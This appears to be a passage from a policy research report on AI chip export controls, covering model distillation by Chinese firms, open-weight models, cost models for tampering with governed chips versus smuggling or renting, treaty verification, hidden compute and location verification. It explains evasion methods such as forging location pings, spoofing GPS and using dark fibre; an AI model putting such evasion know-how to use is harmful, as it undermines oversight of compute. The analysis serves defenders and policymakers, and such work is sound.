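*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reported that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. After Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng. He is the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said that distillation was standard practice across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

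Tian is right that developers routinely distil models, although usually their own. American companies have also trained on competitors' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs. But this defends the practice without answering the specific claims about fraudulent accounts.

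The numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. They are also a poor measure of how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning transcripts it had already extracted. It also says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

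Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training, but the relay also let it serve the requests without using its own chips. The relay is therefore a small exception to the rule that copying a model doesn't save inference compute. At about 30,000 requests a day, it would have replaced few chips, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Moonshot did it because it was short of compute.

### How much ability a student acquires

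Published experiments suggest that distillation works well for some abilities and badly for others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models reproduced ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. People often rated the models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models improved little or not at all on tasks that their training data barely covered.

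DeepSeek got much better results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by distilling its own reasoning model. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on a set of 800,000 examples that included R1's reasoning. The distilled model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. It fell further behind R1 on difficult science questions, scoring 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model of the same size, that model scored only 47% on the mathematics competition.

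These results don't necessarily conflict. The 2023 students had at most 13 billion parameters and learned mainly from finished answers, while DeepSeek's student started from a stronger model and learned from detailed reasoning. A student can probably learn a method of reasoning from relatively few examples, but it can't learn facts that never appear in them.

Anthropic says that in its own tests, distillation delivered "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It has not published the figures, so readers cannot tell how large these effects were. Anthropic adds that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled one.

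Distillation may help explain why Chinese developers are close behind American ones despite having much less compute. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, and cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%. Better algorithms and rented chips could also explain part of why the gap is so small, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much distillation contributes.

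A distiller can keep its copy up to date more easily than a thief can. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But MiniMax still had to wait for the release. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Anyone who wants to copy a model kept private by its developer would have to steal it.

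Developers can also make distillation less effective. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it. Anthropic says its safeguards led Zhipu to give up on distilling the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. The US agencies suggest secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but The Next Web warns that innocent customers could unknowingly get worse answers. If such measures worked, companies that had relied on distillation would need more compute of their own, which could make tampering more attractive to them.

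### Models that anyone can download

Several developers release their models' weights for free, so a company may not need to steal or distil a model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In 2025, it had concluded that any ability at the frontier would probably be widely available in less than a year.

A company that can accept that delay can legally download an open-weight model for free, so it has no reason to pay for tampering just to train one. Open weights also limit the value of a stolen model, because a free one is only a few months behind.

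The four-month lag may not last. If Chinese developers' open models depend heavily on distillation, better defences against it could increase the lag, and a developer could also keep its next model closed. Somebody still has to train these models, so open weights are much less useful to a developer trying to produce the best one.

### When a copy makes tampering less or more attractive

Suppose a Chinese research institute wants a model to look for flaws in its own software, and one four months behind the frontier would be good enough. Training such a model itself with 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100e for three months. Instead, the institute downloads a trillion-parameter model and runs four copies on 64 rented H100s. At $4 an hour each, the chips cost about $4.5 million over two years, and their number is far below the US limit on rentals.

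Governed chips with the same computing power would cost about $2.2 million, so tampering could save the institute at most that much, even if unlocking each chip cost nothing. If finding a tampering method cost $10 million, the institute would have no reason to try, because the copied model has removed nearly all of its demand for compute.

A company might want 20,000 H100e in China to serve paying customers. With its own mediocre model, each H100e would earn $3 an hour, or $52,560 over two years. A governed chip costs $35,000 per H100e, so the company would pay at most $17,560 per H100e to tamper. Renting at $4 an hour or buying smuggled B300s would lose money.

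If the company then steals a much better model, each H100e can earn $12 an hour, or $210,240 over two years. Smuggled B300s are now worth buying at $157,500 per H100e. If the company can't rent 20,000 H100e and would have to wait too long for Huawei's chips, smuggling is its next-best route, and its break-even tampering cost rises to $122,500 per H100e, about seven times what it was before the theft. An open-weight model would probably have a smaller effect, because competitors could offer the same model and drive down the price.

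This assumes that the mechanism stops the chips from running in China at all. A mechanism that only limited the size of training runs, or the number of chips that could work together, would hardly affect the company. Each copy of the model needs only two servers, so the company could serve all its customers on governed chips without breaking the mechanism.

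## How does the risk of being caught change which route is cheapest?

The prices so far mostly leave out what happens if the authorities notice. A buyer may lose some of the chips on the way and face punishment for ordering them. If the authorities seize a share q of the units, and each unit ordered carries a chance p of a punishment that costs the buyer L, then:

expected cost per delivered unit = (c + pL)/(1 − q)

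Here c is the price of a unit. Dividing by 1 − q spreads the cost of the seized units over the ones that arrive.

In the first invented example, a governed chip cost $30,000 and a smuggled one $45,000. If tampering costs $20,000, a tampered chip costs $50,000, so the company smuggles. But if customs officers seize 10% of smuggled chips and the expected punishment, pL, is $5,000 per chip, each smuggled chip that arrives costs $50,000/0.9, or about $55,600. Tampering is then cheaper if it carries no such risk, and the break-even tampering cost rises from $15,000 to about $25,600.

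Tampering usually carries some risk too. Writing qₜ, pₜ and Lₜ for the tamperer's risks:

break-even tampering cost = (1 − qₜ) × expected cost of the next-best route − price of the governed chip − pₜLₜ

If a tamperer also loses 10% of the chips and faces an expected penalty of $5,000 per chip, the break-even falls back to $15,000. Enforcement against smugglers raises the amount of tamper resistance worth having only if smuggling is riskier than tampering.

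An estimate based on market prices can easily count the risk twice. A smuggler paid on delivery bears the loss of any seized chips and charges more for the rest, so a price quoted in Shenzhen already includes that loss. In that case, q should cover only what the buyer loses, such as a deposit on a shipment that never arrives.

The expected penalty per chip also depends on the size of the order. A company with a 10% chance of losing $500 million of American business expects to lose $50 million, which is $5,000 per chip on an order of 10,000 and $50,000 per chip on an order of 1,000. But large orders attract more attention. Epoch AI reports that the appliance company's order for 2,400 H100s was so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. A company that one conviction could bankrupt will probably pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk.

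### Who finds out, and how soon

| Route | Who might notice | When | What the attacker could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The regulator or an inspector | When a report or inspection is due | Licences and future chips, or a treaty |
| Smuggling | Customs, prosecutors, the chipmaker | Often after delivery | Money and undelivered chips; middlemen may lose their liberty |
| Renting abroad | The cloud provider | During the contract | Access and unsaved work |
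| Buying Chinese chips | The supplier and the Chinese government | At purchase | Little, if the buyer has no business abroad |
| Distilling a model | The model's developer | During or after the campaign | Accounts and future access |

Slow detection makes a route cheaper because the attacker can use the chips for longer before being caught. US prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges about ten months after some of the servers had allegedly reached China. By then, those servers could have done nearly half the work of their two-year useful life. Epoch AI notes that the public indictment came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the suspected middleman.

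Smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also discover earlier deals. Epoch AI's assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected is therefore a poor guide to q, especially as its list of cases excludes attempts known to have failed.

Attackers also differ in which losses they care about. A commercial buyer may worry most about money and future supply, while a secret project may prefer an expensive route with few witnesses. Smuggling involves middlemen who might talk, and a cloud provider can see how many chips its customer is using. Tampering with chips in the project's own workshop involves fewer outsiders, but a regulator may still expect reports from those chips.

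### Who pays for breaking US law?

American prosecutors cannot arrest a buyer who stays in China, and Chinese law doesn't forbid the resale of restricted chips. The threat of US punishment therefore adds little to the costs of a buyer with no business ties to the US. It matters more to a company that sells abroad, uses American suppliers or has executives who travel.

Middlemen are much more exposed, because they have to operate where the chips are legally available. All the diversion cases known to Epoch AI went through middlemen. US authorities arrested a Super Micro executive, and Taiwan has also brought charges. Another US case, against the company Hao Global, led to a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

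These penalties still affect the buyer through the price. If a middleman who moves 2,000 chips a year wants another $20 million a year to accept a higher risk of prison, each chip costs $10,000 more. This raises c, though the buyer's pL is still close to zero. In one of Epoch AI's cases from 2024–25, the markup was about $10,400 per H100. That also had to cover transport and profit, so the middlemen probably didn't put a high price on the risk of punishment.

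The United States can punish a Chinese buyer more directly by refusing to sell it chips in future. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. A company allocated 10,000 of them at $37,500 each would save $750 million compared with paying the $112,500 per chip that grey-market sellers were asking in October. If smuggling 5,000 other chips created a 10% chance of losing that allocation, the expected loss would be $15,000 per smuggled chip.

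That threat became much weaker in November because Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, and a company that no longer expects licensed chips has no allocation to lose.

### What labs, covert projects and states have to lose

Ansari groups attackers into three tiers (commercial labs, well-funded covert groups and states) by how capable they are of tampering. These attackers also differ in how much being caught would hurt them.

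If discovery would cost a commercial lab $2 billion in lost business, and tampering with 5,000 chips carries a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $20,000 per chip. A better seal or more frequent inspections might raise that chance to 10%, which would add $20,000 per chip to the expected loss without making the chips harder to open. Ansari thinks that existing protections, such as checking that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, could in principle be enough against the software attacks that labs are most likely to try.

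A covert project in a country with lax authorities may have little to fear from local courts, but discovery could end the project. It can tamper cheaply and hope nobody inspects the chips, or pay more to leave no trace:

effective tampering cost = the lower of (cost without traces) and (cost with traces + pL)

Suppose tampering costs $5,000 per chip if it leaves a broken seal and $60,000 if it leaves no trace. If inspectors have a 40% chance of finding the broken seal and discovery costs the project $100,000 per chip, breaking the seal has an expected cost of $45,000. The project will choose that method because it is cheaper than leaving no trace, but tamper evidence has made tampering nine times as expensive. Without inspections, the cost falls back to $5,000.

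How much a state loses if caught depends on whether it is hiding its actions. A state that secretly violates a treaty wants other countries to keep believing that it complies. Ansari wants tampering to leave evidence, which inspectors could find by examining the chips, cutting up samples to look at their circuits, or spotting inconsistencies in a registry. The nuclear inspections he uses as a model combine accounting for declared material with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

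If China unlocked smuggled chips on its own territory today, it would have no such treaty to lose and no foreign inspectors to deceive, so the defender would have to rely on tamper resistance.

### A treaty that covers every known chip

An international agreement could govern every AI chip that the authorities know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a strict version. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the draft would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform that many operations. The draft would mainly gather chips in monitored data centres, because current chips probably couldn't withstand tampering by a state.

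Buying or renting chips would no longer help a state cheat, because those chips, including Chinese-made ones if China joined, would come with the same monitoring. The state's next-best route would be to use chips it had never declared or to make new ones in secret.

Nobody knows how many chips a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think most of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Some of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate could also be hidden, because their owners have no official import records to match.

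The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a lower estimate, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. If the United States enforced the group's proposed policies well, a Chinese effort that began a year before a deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for later detection, but it assumes a future with far more chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the same percentages of that total would be 22,000 to 308,000 H100e. Even 22,000 would break the draft treaty, although it is well short of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster.

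### How hard would hidden compute be to find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. A cluster that size draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a small building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state actively concealing its sites could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They warn that their 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

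Power records are another clue, but a state could generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

Concealment can also make the compute much less useful. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines putting a 100,000-H100e cluster in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling looked feasible, but repairs did not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half-hour, and technicians would have to raise a capsule to reach its chips or cables.

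A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would add considerable cost and delay. It would also need ships that can lay power cables, and Teague and colleagues think perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world are suitable. They think a state is more likely to use underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industry.

A state could instead split its hidden chips into small groups and train over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes that the draft agreement forbids this, but an evader could deny that any one group was doing anything wrong. If 100,000 chips were in groups of ten and each group had a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, inspectors would find about ten groups, and the state would lose only about 100 chips unless inspectors worked out that the groups were connected. Training this way is harder. The models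 Ansari cites as trained across continents have up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

Secret production looks less promising for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory could not make frontier chips, because the work is too complex and needs too large a plant. A more realistic danger is that a known factory reports fewer chips than it makes. Inspectors could check for this by comparing its reported output with the number of wafers, memory stacks and finished packages passing through the supply chain.

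### Can inspections replace costly resistance?

A hypothetical state wants 100,000 H100e for secret training and values the treaty at $100 billion, or $1 million per H100e. Hidden chips cost $60,000 per H100e, including concealment, and there is a 20% chance that other countries discover the project before it produces anything useful. Discovery ends both the project and the treaty, so p and q are both 20%. The expected cost is ($60,000 + $200,000)/0.8, or $325,000 per useful H100e.

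The state could instead tamper with declared chips, which cost $35,000 per H100e including power. The break-even cost of tampering depends on how likely inspectors are to detect it.

| Chance that inspectors discover the tampering | Break-even tampering cost per H100e |
|---|---|
| 0% | $290,000 |
| 5% | $223,750 |
| 10% | $157,500 |
| 15% | $91,250 |
| 20% | $25,000 |
| 22% or more | No resistance needed |

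If inspectors had more than about a 22% chance of discovering the tampering, the state would prefer the hidden site even if tampering were free. Inspectors therefore only need to be slightly better at catching tampering than other countries are at finding hidden sites. If those countries had a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, inspectors would need about a 51% chance of discovering the tampering to make tamper resistance unnecessary.

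Tamper evidence works less well if the state places little value on the treaty. If it values the treaty at $10 billion instead of $100 billion, inspectors would need about a 33% chance of discovering tampering. Suspicion could also lower that value. O'Gara and colleagues point out that parties who think their rivals are cheating may start racing again for fear of falling behind, and a state in that position has less reason to keep complying.

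Inspectors can get a high chance of discovery without examining every chip. If a share f of the chips shows signs of tampering, and each examination has a chance d of noticing them, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n is roughly:

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Suppose the state has tampered with 1% of the chips at a site and the evidence is always visible. Examining 300 chips then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors notice only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance falls to 78%. Even if the examination destroyed the chips, replacing 300 at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or $90 for every chip at a 100,000-chip site. A reusable seal would make inspection much cheaper.

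The evidence also has to emerge soon enough. A frontier-sized cluster can finish a large training run in about a month, so an inspection every six months might come after the state has trained and copied its model. Cameras can provide some evidence between inspections, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres already use them for security. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to check that it gives the same result. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the AI Futures Project's plan, report that verification might add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That looks cheap, but nobody has yet built a verification system that has to withstand a determined state.

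Inspections after delivery could miss a backdoor that a state built into its own chips during manufacture. The seals would be intact, the chips would match their records, and unlocking each chip might cost almost nothing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against compromise during design and production. A treaty would therefore need checks in factories as well as data centres.

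A state that leaves the treaty openly can expel the inspectors and start unlocking the chips it already has. Tamper resistance then mainly gives other countries more time to respond. A state with a million governed H100e would need 50 days to unlock them all at 20,000 a day, or 500 days at 2,000 a day.

Outside the treaty, the state could also make ungoverned chips openly. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in 2026, China could produce a million H100e in about 14 months. If unlocking the existing chips took much longer than that, the extra time would do little to slow a state in China's position, because it could replace them with new chips first. If other countries needed six months to respond, the defender would want to keep the state from unlocking more than about 5,500 H100e a day.

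## Is tamper resistance worth more when export controls are well enforced?

An attacker with several routes to compute takes the cheapest one, so blocking one route achieves little while another stays cheap. Economists call this a weakest-link system. The standard example, from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, is an imaginary island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a slice of the coast and decides how high a dike to build there. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines how safe everyone is.

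Hal Varian applied the idea to the reliability of computer systems in 2004. In his model, each party weighs its own benefit from a reliable system against the cost of its effort. If reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, nobody gains by doing more than the others, and the party with the least to gain per dollar determines how reliable the system is.

The controls on AI chips are also split among several parties. Chipmakers decide how hard a chip is to tamper with, customs officers and prosecutors pursue smugglers, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decides what Chinese companies may buy or rent.

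### Two measures together

In the running example, a company has $450 million to spend. Over two years, an H100e costs $30,000 as a governed chip before tampering, $45,000 as a smuggled chip without a mechanism, and $60,000 as rented compute. The company gets:

H100e = $450 million ÷ the lowest of ($30,000 + tampering cost), the smuggling price and $60,000

| | Tampering costs $5,000 | Tampering costs $30,000 |
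|---|---|---|
| Smuggling open | 12,857 | 10,000 |
| Smuggling closed | 12,857 | 7,500 |

Closing the smuggling route alone doesn't reduce the number of units the company gets, because it was tampering with governed chips instead of buying smuggled ones. Raising the tampering cost alone denies it 2,857 units, and it then switches to smuggled chips. If the defender does both, every unit costs $60,000 and the company gets 7,500, which is 5,357 fewer than with neither measure. That reduction is larger than the 2,857 units from their separate effects combined, so the measures are complements, and each is worth more when the other is in place.

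The extra benefit comes entirely from raising the tampering cost above $15,000. Raising it from $5,000 to $15,000 denies attackers 2,857 units whether or not smuggling is available. Raising it from $15,000 to $30,000 denies them another 2,500 units, but only if smuggling is unavailable.

This applies to buyers who can get governed chips lawfully. Better enforcement makes tamper resistance less valuable against a company in Shanghai that has to smuggle governed chips before tampering with them. When smuggling is more expensive, a lower tampering cost is enough to make other sources of compute a better deal.

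### Does one weak control excuse neglect of the others?

A customs agency could use these figures to argue that chasing smugglers is pointless until chipmakers make tampering expensive, and a chipmaker could reply that it has no reason to add expensive protection until customs stops the smugglers. If both wait, the company keeps its 12,857 units. This outcome is possible in Varian's model because a party that expects no effort from the others has no reason to make any itself.

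Nvidia has made a similar argument about smuggling. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring pages left open on the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the chips might be elsewhere, with their traffic routed through China. Nvidia did not deny the finding. Its spokesperson said that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, called that "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute, and concluded that smuggling was "a nonfactor".

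Court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have caught. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's conclusion. A small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales can be a large share of China's compute.

Rather than dispute the numbers, one can reply that the defender should first raise the cost of whichever route is cheapest, because that works without anybody else's help. In the example, that means raising the cost of tampering to $15,000. After that, lead time matters more than order. Petrie and Aarne estimated that sturdy new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build and spread, whereas the asking price of a smuggled B300 server rose fivefold in one year. A chipmaker that waited for smuggling to end before starting its design would finish years too late.

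A believable promise to enforce export controls also makes hardening a better investment. Suppose raising the tampering cost from $15,000 to $30,000 would cost the defender $20 million. If smuggling is certain to be closed off by then, the defender pays $8,000 for each of the 2,500 units denied. If the chance is only 60%, the expected number of units denied falls to 1,500 and the cost rises to about $13,300 each. American policy has not been very believable, because Washington has tightened some controls while approving hundreds of thousands of H200s for China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* in 2025, argued that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and warned that it might not always care.

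Partial measures are also useful because smugglers can't supply unlimited chips. If they can deliver only 4,000 and tampering costs $30,000, the company gets 8,500 units. If customs officers halve the smugglers' capacity to 2,000, it gets 8,000. Closing the route completely would reduce this to 7,500, so halving capacity achieves half the benefit. With tampering at $20,000, halving capacity reduces the company's total by only 200 units, and with tampering at $5,000 it makes no difference. The two measures are still complements, but each can be worth having even when the other is imperfect.

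### When enforcement relies on the chip

Location verification ties enforcement to tamper resistance more directly. A smuggler who takes a chip to China can forge its replies to the location server's signals (pings), or let it go silent and hope that nobody investigates. The smuggler will choose whichever is cheaper:

added cost per smuggled chip = the lower of (cost of forging the reply) and (chance of a penalty for silence × size of the penalty)

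Suppose the penalty, including lost future business, is $50,000 per chip.

| Chance that silence leads to a penalty | Added cost if forging costs $2,000 | Added cost if forging costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 40% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $20,000 |

If forging a reply costs $2,000, hiring more investigators can't add more than $2,000 to the cost of smuggling. If investigators follow up so rarely that smugglers face only a 2% chance of a penalty, making the chip's private key cost more than $1,000 to extract is a waste. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether technical controls in chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. On these figures they can't, because the check adds almost nothing to the cost of smuggling unless somebody acts on the results.

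How much the check would reduce smuggling depends on the smugglers' margin. An added cost of $20,000 would be less than 7% of the gap between Chinese and US prices for a B300 in December 2026, but it could have eliminated the gap for a B200 in July 2025.

The most obvious way to forge a reply is to extract the key. A 2026 conference paper by Tee and Happel, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, proposes recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A real system would have to do this for perhaps a million chips, where an error rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 mistakes. It would also face owners trying to imitate somebody else's chip.

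Timing a chip's replies has weaknesses too, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer within about a millisecond to rule China out. A regulator can get a tighter estimate by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned in its 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* that an attacker could then make a chip appear closer than it is by using dark fibre, private optical cable without the usual congestion and detours.

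The check also misses chips that haven't been switched on. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report, Avellar (2026) notes that delay-based checks give little information during shipping and warehousing, and that smugglers often divert chips in transit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to deal with this by sending employees to watch the production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. That was expensive and open to abuse. A cheaper solution is to record where each chip should be and investigate any chip that never responds from there.

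Many chips will be silent for innocent reasons. Suppose BIS tracks a million exported chips, 1% are offline for repairs at any time, and smugglers have taken another 5,000. About 15,000 chips are then silent, and a third of them have been smuggled. Investigators could start with customers who have lost contact with whole racks, or with chips that have been silent for months.

Avellar suggests checking first with pings, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. She also recommends comparing a customer's stated purpose with public records of its business. That comparison might have helped when more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* CNAS (2025) likewise recommended combining location verification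 with stricter checks by chip companies and their distributors, and a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands.

Avellar argues that a mechanism can be valuable even if attackers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. The table supports her, but the benefit may be small if BIS can't follow up. She describes BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and expects even the larger budget requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

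### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public assessment of methods for tracking AI chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an October interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise listed the candidates as physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, network or ping.

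Only physical inspections and pings passed all four tests. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. GPS is accurate to within a few metres, but IAPS noted in 2024 that someone could fake a GPS signal for about $200. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, which would usually be enough to identify the country.

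CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and inspections would detect per dollar. Inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. This is strong evidence for searching with pings first, though a failed ping only raises the suspicion that a chip is missing, which an inspector can then confirm. CSET recommends using both.

The expected cost has risen since 2024, when IAPS thought a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS later estimated, according to Transformer, that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Existing cloud servers might be cheaper. CSET now calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Across a million chips, even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per chip, but that doesn't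 cover investigations or better protection for the keys.

CSET expects location verification to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter. Location verification would therefore be a reasonable addition to ordinary enforcement, but a government that relied on it alone would be taking a large risk.

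CSET would initially let companies choose any method that met the four criteria, and BIS could later require whichever worked best. CSET also wants one organisation to track each chip's intended location, even after a resale, and an independent body certified by BIS to run the servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software instead sends the chips' signed readings to Nvidia's own verification servers. This makes the seller responsible for finding out whether its chips have been diverted.

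### Three bills for different routes

Congress is considering three bills that would each make a different set of routes more expensive.

| Bill | What it would do | Route it would make dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect diversion of advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad | Licensed purchases and renting |
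| MATCH Act | Restrict more sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Chinese-made chips |

The Chip Security Act would accept periodic on-site audits as an alternative to location checks, according to the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for the visit. Smugglers would have a reason to attack the chip's key if the Commerce Department chose location checks, but the key's strength would matter much less if it chose audits.

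The committee's version would give the department up to a year to require some security mechanism, twice as long as the original bill allowed. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including failed attempts, which would make tamper evidence useful even where tamper resistance was weak.

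The AI Overwatch Act might change little at first, because the administration already refuses to let China buy Blackwell chips and Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s. It would be valuable as a commitment, because Congress would have to change the law before the president could approve such sales. Its provisions on remote access could also give the November rule on renting a firmer legal basis.

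The MATCH Act would restrict what companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to Chinese chipmakers. The United States would first negotiate with its allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies anyway. Lawmakers have softened one part to let companies service restricted machines already in China with American permission, Eastland reports. The act would probably affect the supply of Chinese chips slowly, since existing factories would keep running.

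The bills could reinforce one another, but Chinese chips limit the effect. For a company that lawfully holds governed chips, ending large rentals would raise the break-even from about $35,000 per H100e to about $122,500, the figure for smuggled B300s. Ending smuggling as well might hardly change it, because the break-even against Huawei's 950DT at 30% utilisation is $121,700. Much more hardening would be worthwhile against a company that could get enough Chinese chips only if those chips became scarcer or more expensive.

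All three bills have a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to approve adding them to the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House had passed its own version in July by 219 votes to 206, while a Senate vote to begin debate failed. Both chambers still have to pass the compromise text, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but late changes are possible. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act.

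### What the industry and the supporters say

Chip companies have mainly objected that location tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

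Nvidia's decision on 30 November to require Fleet Intelligence from cloud companies abroad has since weakened the objection. But the product shows only that Nvidia can locate a cooperative customer's chips. The association is right that the technology is largely untested, at least against owners determined to fake their chips' location.

The association and another trade group, TechNet, also warned in 2025 that the requirements would be burdensome and might not achieve their goals. A related worry is that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead. This could matter in a few years, but for now Huawei can't even meet demand in China, so foreign buyers would struggle to switch.

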